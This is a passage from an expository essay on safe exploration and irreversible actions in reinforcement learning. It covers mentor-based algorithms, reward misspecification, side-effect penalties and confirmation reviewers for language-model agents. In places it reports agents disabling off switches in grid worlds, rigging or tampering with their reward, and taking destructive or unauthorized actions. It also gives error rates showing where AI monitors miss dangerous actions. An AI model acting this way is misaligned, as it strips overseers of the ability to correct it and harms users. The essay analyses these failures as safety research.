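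When Mentee doesn't defer, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. Cohen and colleagues proved that, if its horizon is bounded, as with a fixed discount factor, then with probability 1

- the probability of deferring goes to zero, and
- the value Mentee obtains is, in the limit, at least what the mentor would obtain.

Mentee defers to its mentor less and less because it starts with finite uncertainty. If β, its probability of deferring, exceeded some fixed positive level infinitely often, Mentee would gain more information than its initial uncertainty allows. Once it has little left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict what would happen if it followed the mentor's policy. If that policy were clearly better than its own, Mentee would switch to it.

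Like asymptotic optimality, this standard starts from wherever the agent is now, so Mentee still meets it after entering the robot's bad region. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe. The agent may still destroy itself when it acts on its own beliefs after generalizing badly from what it has seen.

In experiments, Mentee navigated a 10 by 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 at each step. A trap gave a reward of −30 at every step forever, and each cell contained one with probability 0.2. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor while deferring to it on only about 7 percent of steps. Mentee also did better than Thompson sampling and two other agents, Inq and BayesExp, which explore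 on their own to gain information. Those three kept exploring until they fell into traps.

Mentee would avoid unfamiliar cells when acting alone because of its prior. Each agent began by assuming that a cell was equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. An unknown cell therefore had an expected reward of about −7 per step, so an agent that maximized expected reward had good reason to stay out. The mentor's random walk showed Mentee which cells were safe, and Mentee could then return to any dispensers among them.

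Every one-way region in this grid was harmful, so the mentor lost nothing by avoiding them all. The experiment shows that a weak mentor can keep an agent out of bad regions, but it didn't test whether one can get an agent into a good region.

### Asking when a state is unfamiliar

An agent in the real world rarely sees exactly the same state twice, so it can't ask the mentor about every state. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, each described by n numbers, and have the agent transfer what it learns between similar states. The agent starts with no knowledge of the environment and never sees its rewards. It learns from the mentor only what the mentor would do in the current state.

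Their main assumption, local generalization, is that an action the mentor takes in one state works nearly as well as the mentor's own choice in a similar state. Let πᵐ(s) be the mentor's action in state s, and P(s, a) the probabilities of the possible next states after action a. Then for any two states s and s′,

‖P(s, πᵐ(s)) − P(s, πᵐ(s′))‖ ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖.

The left side is the largest difference the choice of action can make to the probability of any outcome. The right side is a constant L times the distance between the states. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably also right for a similar spot of 3.1 mm. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a good description of the two cases would have to place them far apart. Without this assumption, no agent can be sure of avoiding catastrophe, even when the mentor's policy is simple.

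The agent predicts what the mentor would do, then searches its records for a state within a distance ε of the current one in which the mentor took that action. If it finds one, it follows the prediction. If not, the state is unfamiliar, so the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor does. It also asks occasionally at random to improve its predictions.

The proof reaches its result through three reductions, each of which turns an algorithm for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

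If an agent sees the mentor's choice after every step, known algorithms can learn to predict that choice with about log T mistakes in T steps, provided the mentor's policy belongs to a known and fairly simple class. If the agent instead asks on only k of the T steps on average, chosen at random, it learns more slowly and makes about (T/k) · log k mistakes.

**Avoiding catastrophe.** Some of those mistakes might be fatal, so the agent also runs the check for unfamiliar states. It can then make a mistake only in a state within ε of one where the mentor took the same action. By local generalization, each mistake adds at most Lε to the probability of a catastrophe.

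To extend their result from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward, Plaut and colleagues keep the same algorithm and prove that its total regret is at most about T times the bound on the total risk of catastrophe.

Avoiding catastrophe leads to high reward here because the agent never sees rewards and has to be safe under every possible definition of catastrophe. A robot that always stays at home avoids catastrophe in the ordinary sense, but if the mentor goes into the good region, the catastrophe might be getting left behind at home. To be safe under every definition, the agent must end up, with high probability, where the mentor would have ended up.

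The proof makes this precise by splitting regret in two. Plaut and colleagues imagine the mentor and the agent each running alone from the same start. The mentor's total reward minus the agent's is the sum of

- state-based regret, which is the reward of the mentor's actions in the mentor's states, minus the reward of the mentor's actions in the agent's states, and
- action-based regret, which is the reward of the mentor's actions in the agent's states, minus the reward of the agent's own actions there.

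Suppose the region is bad, the mentor stays at home and the robot enters. Inside, the mentor could do no better than the robot, so the action-based regret is zero from then on. The state-based regret is 0.4 per step, because the robot is somewhere worse than the mentor. The bound by Plaut and colleagues includes this loss, but Mentee's guarantee does not. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent strays from the mentor's path with probability at most δ, its state-based regret over T steps is at most about δT.

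The remaining choice is how often to ask. Plaut and colleagues set k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). For n = 1 and a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 32 mistakes. Each adds about 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe, for a total of about 3 percent. Both the regret and the number of questions then grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

| Numbers describing a state (n) | Exponent | Questions in a million steps | Steps until the agent asks only 1 percent of the time |
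|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 10⁴⁴ |

The table again leaves out constants and logarithms. In theory the agent becomes self-sufficient for every n, but with ten numbers per state it would still ask about half the time after a million steps. The exponent is high because the agent has to ask at points throughout the state space, and the number of points grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a set of earlier recordings could greatly reduce that number. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, in part because it needs a perfect way to detect unfamiliar states, which nobody has.

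### A mentor who never enters the good region

The robot's world has only thirteen states, so dimension isn't a problem, but the mentor may be. Suppose the region is good, but the mentor always stays at home, out of habit or because somebody told it never to do anything irreversible. A robot that copies this mentor has no regret relative to the mentor, but it loses 0.3 per step relative to the best policy, as it would under a permanent ban.

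This mentor satisfies every condition in the theorem by Plaut and colleagues, because they allow the mentor to be suboptimal. The guarantee therefore holds, but it guarantees only about 0.5 per step. Their algorithm also can't improve on this mentor, because it takes an action only if the mentor has taken it in the current state or a similar one. The robot therefore never enters the region, however long it runs. Telling the robot the region's rewards wouldn't help, because the algorithm doesn't use them.

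Mentee might enter the region, but not because of anything the mentor does. With γ close to 1, it enters if it thinks the probability that the region is good is above about 57 percent. Its beliefs about the mentor and the environment are separate, so when the mentor stays at home, Mentee learns only that this mentor stays at home. It would learn no more if the mentor stayed out because it knew the region was bad, and at p = 0.6 it would still enter. Its guarantee holds even if it stays out of a good region or enters a bad one.

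This mentor fails Kosoy's second condition, so the guarantee doesn't apply. When the region is good, a sane mentor must enter with probability greater than ε, and this one never does. If a designer used the algorithm anyway, the robot would count each stay at home as evidence that the region is bad. Every hypothesis on its list includes a sane mentor, so it can't tell a timid mentor from one who knows about a danger. With ε = 0.1, after 88 delegations it would be more than 99.99 percent sure that the region is bad, although the region is good.

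The condition is easy to meet in one respect, because even a small chance that the mentor enters makes a large difference. The table assumes that the robot starts by giving the good case even odds, knows how often the mentor enters good regions, and delegates at every step until the probability of the good case falls below 1 in 10,000.

| Chance per step that the mentor enters a good region | Delegations needed to rule out the good case | Average loss from waiting if the region is good |
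|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 88 | 3 |
| 1% | 917 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 9,206 | 300 |
| 0 | no number is enough | 0.3 per step, forever |

Over a million steps, the robot loses about 300 units of reward on average if its mentor enters a good region once in a thousand opportunities, and about 300,000 if the mentor never enters. There is also a chance of up to 1 in 10,000 that the robot gives up too early, which adds at most about 30 units to the average loss.

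A designer can test a mentor for this kind of timidity before relying on it, for example by offering it simulated one-way regions that the designer knows are good. A mentor that enters such regions at least 10 percent of the time has less than a 1 percent chance of staying out 44 times in a row. The test is useful only if the mentor behaves the same way when the consequences are real.

| Approach | What it requires of the mentor | What the agent attains | What the robot does if the mentor never enters the good region |
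|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative reinforcement learning | Never enters a harmful trap, and sometimes takes an optimal action | Nearly the best possible reward from the start | Concludes that the region is bad and stays out |
| Mentee | No minimum skill, but exploration is only as safe as the mentor | In the limit, at least the mentor's value from wherever the agent is | Follows its own prior belief |
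| Asking in unfamiliar states | Takes actions that also work in similar states | Nearly the mentor's reward from the start | Copies the mentor and stays out |

### Is a sane mentor too much to ask for?

A mentor that doesn't know which case the robot is in can't be sane in both. It sees the same things from home in either case, so it enters the region with the same probability q. Sanity requires q = 0 in the bad case and q > ε in the good case. A mentor that is sane in both must therefore know what the robot is trying to learn, namely which case it is in, or at least act as if it knew.

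People often lack such knowledge. Kosoy conceded in 2017 that the requirement is "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". She added that it makes the theory unsuitable for the use she cares about most, an AI that helps people prevent catastrophes, because the mentor must already be able to avoid every catastrophe alone.

Kosoy replies that the knowledge has to come from somewhere, since no algorithm can solve a problem like Heaven or Hell without it. She argues that for any task people can already do, somebody has this knowledge, and the difficulty is getting it into the machine. Much of it is intuitive and hard to write down as a formal prior, so it may be easier to let a person take over at critical moments. This argument is convincing for surgery, where surgeons already know which cuts they can't undo, but less convincing for a region that nobody has ever entered.

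She proved a weaker result for a mentor who has beliefs instead of knowledge, in a related setting where only the mentor knows the reward. If the agent regards the mentor's beliefs as well calibrated, and the mentor acts almost rationally on them, the agent does nearly as well in the long run as the best policy given those beliefs. If the mentor gives the good case a probability of 0.6 and there is no way to learn more, the robot would enter and expect a reward of 0.52 per step. The mentor's uncertainty then limits what the robot can achieve, as the robot's own uncertainty did before.

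Avoiding dangerous actions may also require less understanding than the objection assumes. Cohen and colleagues note that a mentor may never carry out some very dangerous sequences of actions, even without recognizing the danger, because they are complicated and unfamiliar. For example, a person with no knowledge of chemistry is unlikely to make nerve gas by accident. But unfamiliarity also keeps mentors from complicated plans that would turn out well, so it makes Kosoy's first condition easier to meet and the second harder.

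The objection is harder to answer once the agent has been acting for a while, because the mentor's sanity has to hold in every state, including states the agent has created. Suppose an agent is halfway through building a nuclear reactor and delegates the next step to a mentor who has never heard of reactors. The mentor may act sensibly in its own life and still do something disastrous here. Kosoy proposes that the mentor keep a diary of its reasoning whenever it is in control. If the mentor wouldn't start building a reactor without first reading an explanation of reactors, the agent should follow that pattern and write the explanation before going ahead. Kosoy has not formalized this idea. It also assumes that writing in the diary has no side effects, which could be false if an explanation is persuasive but wrong.

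Later work relaxes the requirement that the mentor can avoid every catastrophe alone. In one variant, the agent can mitigate catastrophes that the mentor couldn't handle without it, according to *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Kosoy was a research associate.

Capable mentors can also be expensive or unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can abstain from acting. The agent experiments only with inputs similar enough to familiar ones that a mistake can't be catastrophic, and its regret is sublinear when inputs arrive independently from a fixed distribution. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent cannot safely learn when acting is better than abstaining, and sublinear regret is impossible. For the robot, abstaining means staying at home. If nothing at home resembles the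 region, a robot that follows this rule never enters, and in the good case it loses the same 0.3 per step as a robot with a timid mentor.

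## Does the case for entering hold when the reward may be wrong?

Signals and simulators help the robot predict how much reward it will collect in the region. But the designer chose that reward as a stand-in for what people want, and may have chosen badly.

Suppose the robot is certain that the region gives 0.8 per step, because it will dig up ore there and its reward counts the kilograms. With probability q, the ore is worthless and the region's true value to people is 0. The home loop really is worth 0.5. Entering then has an expected true gain of 0.8(1 − q), so it beats staying only if

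0.8(1 − q) > 0.5, which means q < 3/8.

This resembles the earlier break-even belief, but the robot can't improve its estimate of q by collecting more reward data, because its scale shows the same weight whether or not the ore is valuable. An estimate of 0.2 will still be 0.2 after a million readings. To improve it, the robot needs evidence from somebody who knows what the reward was supposed to measure.

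Entering also removes the chance to correct the mistake. While the robot is at home, a designer who discovers the ore is worthless can rewrite the reward, and the robot will stay on its loop. Once it is inside, correcting the reward doesn't help, because nothing the robot can do there has any value. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a faulty reward. The equipment stays broken even if the designers fix the reward immediately.

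With q = 0.2, entering now has an expected true gain of 0.64. If the robot waits for a designer to check the ore, the expected gain is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74. The option value of waiting is therefore 0.10 per step.

A robot that treats its reward as correct doesn't count this benefit. Measured by that reward, each step of waiting loses 0.3, and an unfavourable verdict would reduce the robot's gain from 0.8 to 0.5, so the prospect of a correction gives it a reason to enter sooner.

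### Corrupted rewards as traps

Kosoy argues that traps, by which she means lasting losses of value, are central to the idea of AI risk. Attacks on the user, corruption of the channel that delivers the reward, and harmful self-modification can all count as traps.

Suppose the robot could rewire its scale at home to show a reward of 1 at every step. This would earn more measured reward than any other action, even entering the good region, but it would be a disaster by the true reward if the robot then stopped doing anything useful. An agent that looks for traps using the measured reward will miss this one. A mentor who judges by the true reward could avoid it.

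Whether the rewiring meets Kosoy's formal definition depends on whether the model treats repairing the scale as a choice, because her definition considers the best policy the agent could still follow. Self-modification fits the definition more easily. If the robot replaces its own program with a worse one that it will never change, it has no later choices, and the new program determines all its future value.

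A designer might instead let the robot learn what people want while it acts. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues explain how this can go wrong. In their main example, a child asks a parent which career to value and treats the answer as final. Banking would give a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its own goal by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. They show that it can lead an agent to steer what it learns even when doing so is certain to reduce its reward under every goal it is considering.

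Preventing the agent from shifting the odds isn't enough. In another example, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each goal still has a probability of one half, but the agent swaps them because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

The safer design makes the reward depend only on facts that the agent can't influence, and treats people's answers as evidence about those facts. Suppose the robot is at q = 0.2. If the designer's verdict defines what is valuable, the robot expects 0.8 per step from talking the designer into approving. If the verdict is only evidence about the ore, that approval leaves q at 0.2, and entering is worth 0.64. An honest verdict is worth 0.74, so the robot has a reason to seek one.

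### Relative reachability

A designer may know that the reward is incomplete without knowing what is missing. One remedy is a penalty for changing the environment more than the task requires. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), the agent's reward becomes

r − β · d(s; s′),

where s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state that the agent would be in if it had done nothing, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The deviation d measures how much harder it has become to reach other states:

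d(s; s′) = (1/N) · Σ max{R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0}, summed over all N states x.

R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s. It is 0 if the agent can't reach x from s. Otherwise, the undiscounted version is 1 if the agent is certain to arrive, and the discounted version is smaller for longer journeys.

The relative reachability penalty depends on how much the agent destroys. A simpler penalty, for losing the ability to return to the baseline, reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase incurs no further penalty for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues compared the two penalties in a grid world where a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it stays forever, or take a slightly longer route and push it aside. Neither route lets the agent restore the original arrangement. With the simpler penalty, the agent pushed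 the box into the corner. With relative reachability, it took the longer route, which leaves more positions of the box reachable.

The choice of baseline caused other problems. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, an agent with the discounted version rescued a vase from a belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. A stepwise baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action, avoided both problems.

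These results show that the penalty can work, but tuning it was easier than it would be in practice. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues chose the β that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer truly wanted, and a designer with a faulty reward has no such measure.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), protects the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest discounted reward that the agent could get under function i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

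penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

with both sums taken over the auxiliary functions. The idea is that different goals often depend on the same things. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and the goal that the designer should have specified may be one of them.

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, to keep the agent open to correction. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage the agent from disabling its off switch when the designers are about to use it, because the agent would keep abilities that it would otherwise lose.

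Turner and colleagues tested this in one of five small grid worlds. A planning agent with full AUP left the switch alone, while agents with relative reachability or a losses-only version of AUP disabled it. Full AUP produced the best outcome in all five worlds, compared with three for relative reachability and two for a standard learner. Turner and colleagues attribute relative reachability's failures to its baseline and its losses-only penalty, and they expect it to pass all five tests with AUP's design choices. A version of AUP that learned without a model of the environment also disabled the switch, because its lookahead was too short to capture the full effect.

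The agents used 30 random auxiliary functions by default, though five were enough. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later applied AUP to much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. Preserving the agent's ability to achieve a single random goal was enough for it to complete its task and avoid many side effects.

### How large a penalty keeps the robot at home?

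In the five grid worlds, an agent with λ above 1 never stepped onto the goal. Stepping onto it ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty divided by its scale was therefore 1, and the step was worth 1 − λ, which is negative for such an agent.

The robot needs a much larger λ because its reward continues after it enters and it doesn't lose every other goal. Suppose the auxiliary functions give each state a random reward between 0 and 1, with little discounting. The best average reward the robot can attain is about 0.64 from home and 0.50 from inside. Entering reduces this average by about 22 percent, which gives a one-time penalty of 0.22λ.

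The robot can reach all thirteen states from home but only three from inside the region, so the deviation under undiscounted relative reachability is 10/13, or 0.77. The robot incurs this penalty at every step inside if the baseline is a robot that never left home, but only once if the baseline is stepwise and looks ahead to the end of the passage.

| Penalty | What entering adds | Strength that blocks entry with 1,000 steps left | Strength that blocks entry with a million steps left |
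|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, compared with never leaving | 0.77β per step inside | β = 0.38 | β = 0.39 |
| Relative reachability, stepwise | 0.77β once | β = 380 | β = 390,000 |
| AUP | 0.22λ once | λ ≈ 1,300 | λ ≈ 1.4 million |

A one-time penalty has to grow with the horizon, like the fixed penalties for irreversible actions discussed earlier. The recurring penalty doesn't, and with the right β it leads to the right decision. The expected true loss inside the region is 0.8q per step, and setting β = 1.04q makes the penalty equal to it. The robot then enters when q is below 3/8 and stays out when q is above it.

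However, the designer has to know q to choose that β. The deviation contains no information about whether the ore is valuable. It also changes with the map, as the earlier count of cycles did. Adding a lamp that doubles the number of states inside lowers the deviation from 0.77 to 0.63, although the robot gives up just as much.

### When the irreversible change is the purpose

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that impact penalties don't distinguish harmful changes from neutral or good ones. In their example, an AI system running a chemical plant is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, so it may prefer a reaction that produces a little toxic waste to one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. If the system found a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, the penalty would discourage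 that too.

Changing the strength of the penalty doesn't solve this problem. In the chemical plant, a strong penalty shuts down production and a weak one allows the toxic reaction. The useful range can also be so narrow that a designer who starts with a strong penalty and lowers it in fixed steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that causes harm. Over a million steps, for example, the robot stays home at β = 0.40 and enters at β = 0.38, whether the region is valuable or worthless.

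With AUP, the designer can partly answer the objection by choosing auxiliary functions that reflect which changes matter. Lindner and colleagues reply that the designer may get those functions wrong too.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), the agent receives an extra reward for remaining able to do other tasks later. Before the current task ends, this extra reward is

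β · (1 − γ) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s),

where F(i) is the probability that task i comes next and Vᵢ(s) is how well the agent could do it from state s. At the end of the task, the factor 1 − γ becomes 1. A further version ignores tasks that would have become impossible anyway, so that the agent has no reason to stop other people's irreversible actions.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task reward in worlds where the agent couldn't finish without doing something irreversible, such as collecting coins that then disappear. A bonus for being able to return to the start didn't help, because the agent lost the bonus whatever it did. With this bonus, the agent caused one side effect per episode in the box world, two in a two-box puzzle and three in a three-box puzzle, the same as without a bonus. Calculating the future-task reward exactly reduced side effects to zero in the first two worlds but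 ran out of memory in the third. A neural network approximation averaged 0.22, 0.53 and 1.04 side effects in the three worlds, respectively.

This works well when the task reward is right and omits only incidental damage. Krakovna and colleagues set β as high as possible while still letting the agent complete its task, which discourages damage the task doesn't require. If the robot's task is to dig ore in the region, the same rule lets it enter whatever the value of q, because the task requires entry and the error is in the task itself.

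In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the strength of an AUP-like penalty after each observed loss, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target. This adjustment comes too late for a robot that enters only once, because the first loss is observed after the robot has entered.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty should prompt the agent to ask the designer, instead of being subtracted from the reward. The robot could then still enter a valuable region. If q is 1 percent and the robot has 1,000 steps left, an honest and accurate answer saves an average of 5 units of reward, so asking is worthwhile if it loses fewer than 5 units.

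### Language-model agents that ask first

Developers of language-model agents have adopted a similar approach. These agents can delete files, send messages and spend money on a user's behalf, and the user's instructions usually leave out part of what the user wants. In early 2025, OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. The *Operator System Card* warns of mistakes that are hard to reverse, and lists confirmation prompts before critical actions among the agent's safeguards.

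OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports test results for such confirmations. The largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for general confirmations, where 1 is the best score. These scores don't separate missed confirmations from needless ones. In a different test, the model had to finish a task without overwriting a user's changes. It scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, slightly below the previous model's 0.88, and 0.44 for both avoiding them and completing the task correctly.

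Anthropic has published separate error rates for Claude Code, its programming agent. By default, the agent used to ask the user before running commands or changing files. In "auto mode", a second AI model reviews risky actions and blocks those that seem dangerous or go beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives these results:

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real cases | Ordinary actions needlessly blocked, out of 10,000 |
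|---|---|---|
| Fast first check alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| First check, then careful reasoning about what it flagged | 17% | 0.4% |

Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous. Over 10,000 actions, the second check prevents about 810 needless blocks but lets through about one more dangerous action. The check is worth using if the average dangerous action does less harm than about 780 needless blocks. Deleting a scratch file probably does less harm than that, but deleting the only copy of a company's database does more.

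In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" code doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the code's history. The sample of 52 is small, so the true miss rate could be well above or below 17 percent.

People asked to approve every action may catch fewer dangerous ones than an automated check does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts rejected about 5 percent.

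Asking therefore helps much less if the person answers out of habit. If the robot's designer caught a worthless region only 13.6 percent of the time, the benefit of asking would fall from 5 units to about 0.7. The testers may have been less careful than real users, since they were in a test environment and not working on their own projects. But real users seem to consider some questions more carefully than others. They reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. A few questions about important decisions may protect users better than hundreds about routine commands.

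Auto mode did much worse on deliberately ambiguous cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test in which actions the user had authorized closely resembled unauthorized ones. Auto mode missed 81.0 percent of the unauthorized actions and blocked 19.8 percent of the authorized ones. The test contained only 253 actions, chosen to be difficult, so these figures don't estimate everyday error rates. They suggest that auto mode is least reliable when the user's wishes are unclear, which is when asking the user would be most useful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

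Newer models may need to be stopped less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorized transactions or deleting data. According to Tenten, a site for developers, unintended behaviour in OpenAI's computer-use test fell from 22.0 percent with Sol to 2.4 percent with Astra. Adding an automatic reviewer reduced the rates to 4.3 percent for Sol and 1.8 percent for Astra.

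Approving actions one at a time is also weak when an agent works for hours or days. OpenAI concluded in July 2026 that monitoring single actions is no longer enough to track what such an agent is trying to do overall. The robot takes ten steps to reach the region, but only the first is a choice. If a reviewer approves that step into the passage because it looks harmless, and plans to ask about the ore at the other end, it will be too late to turn the robot back.
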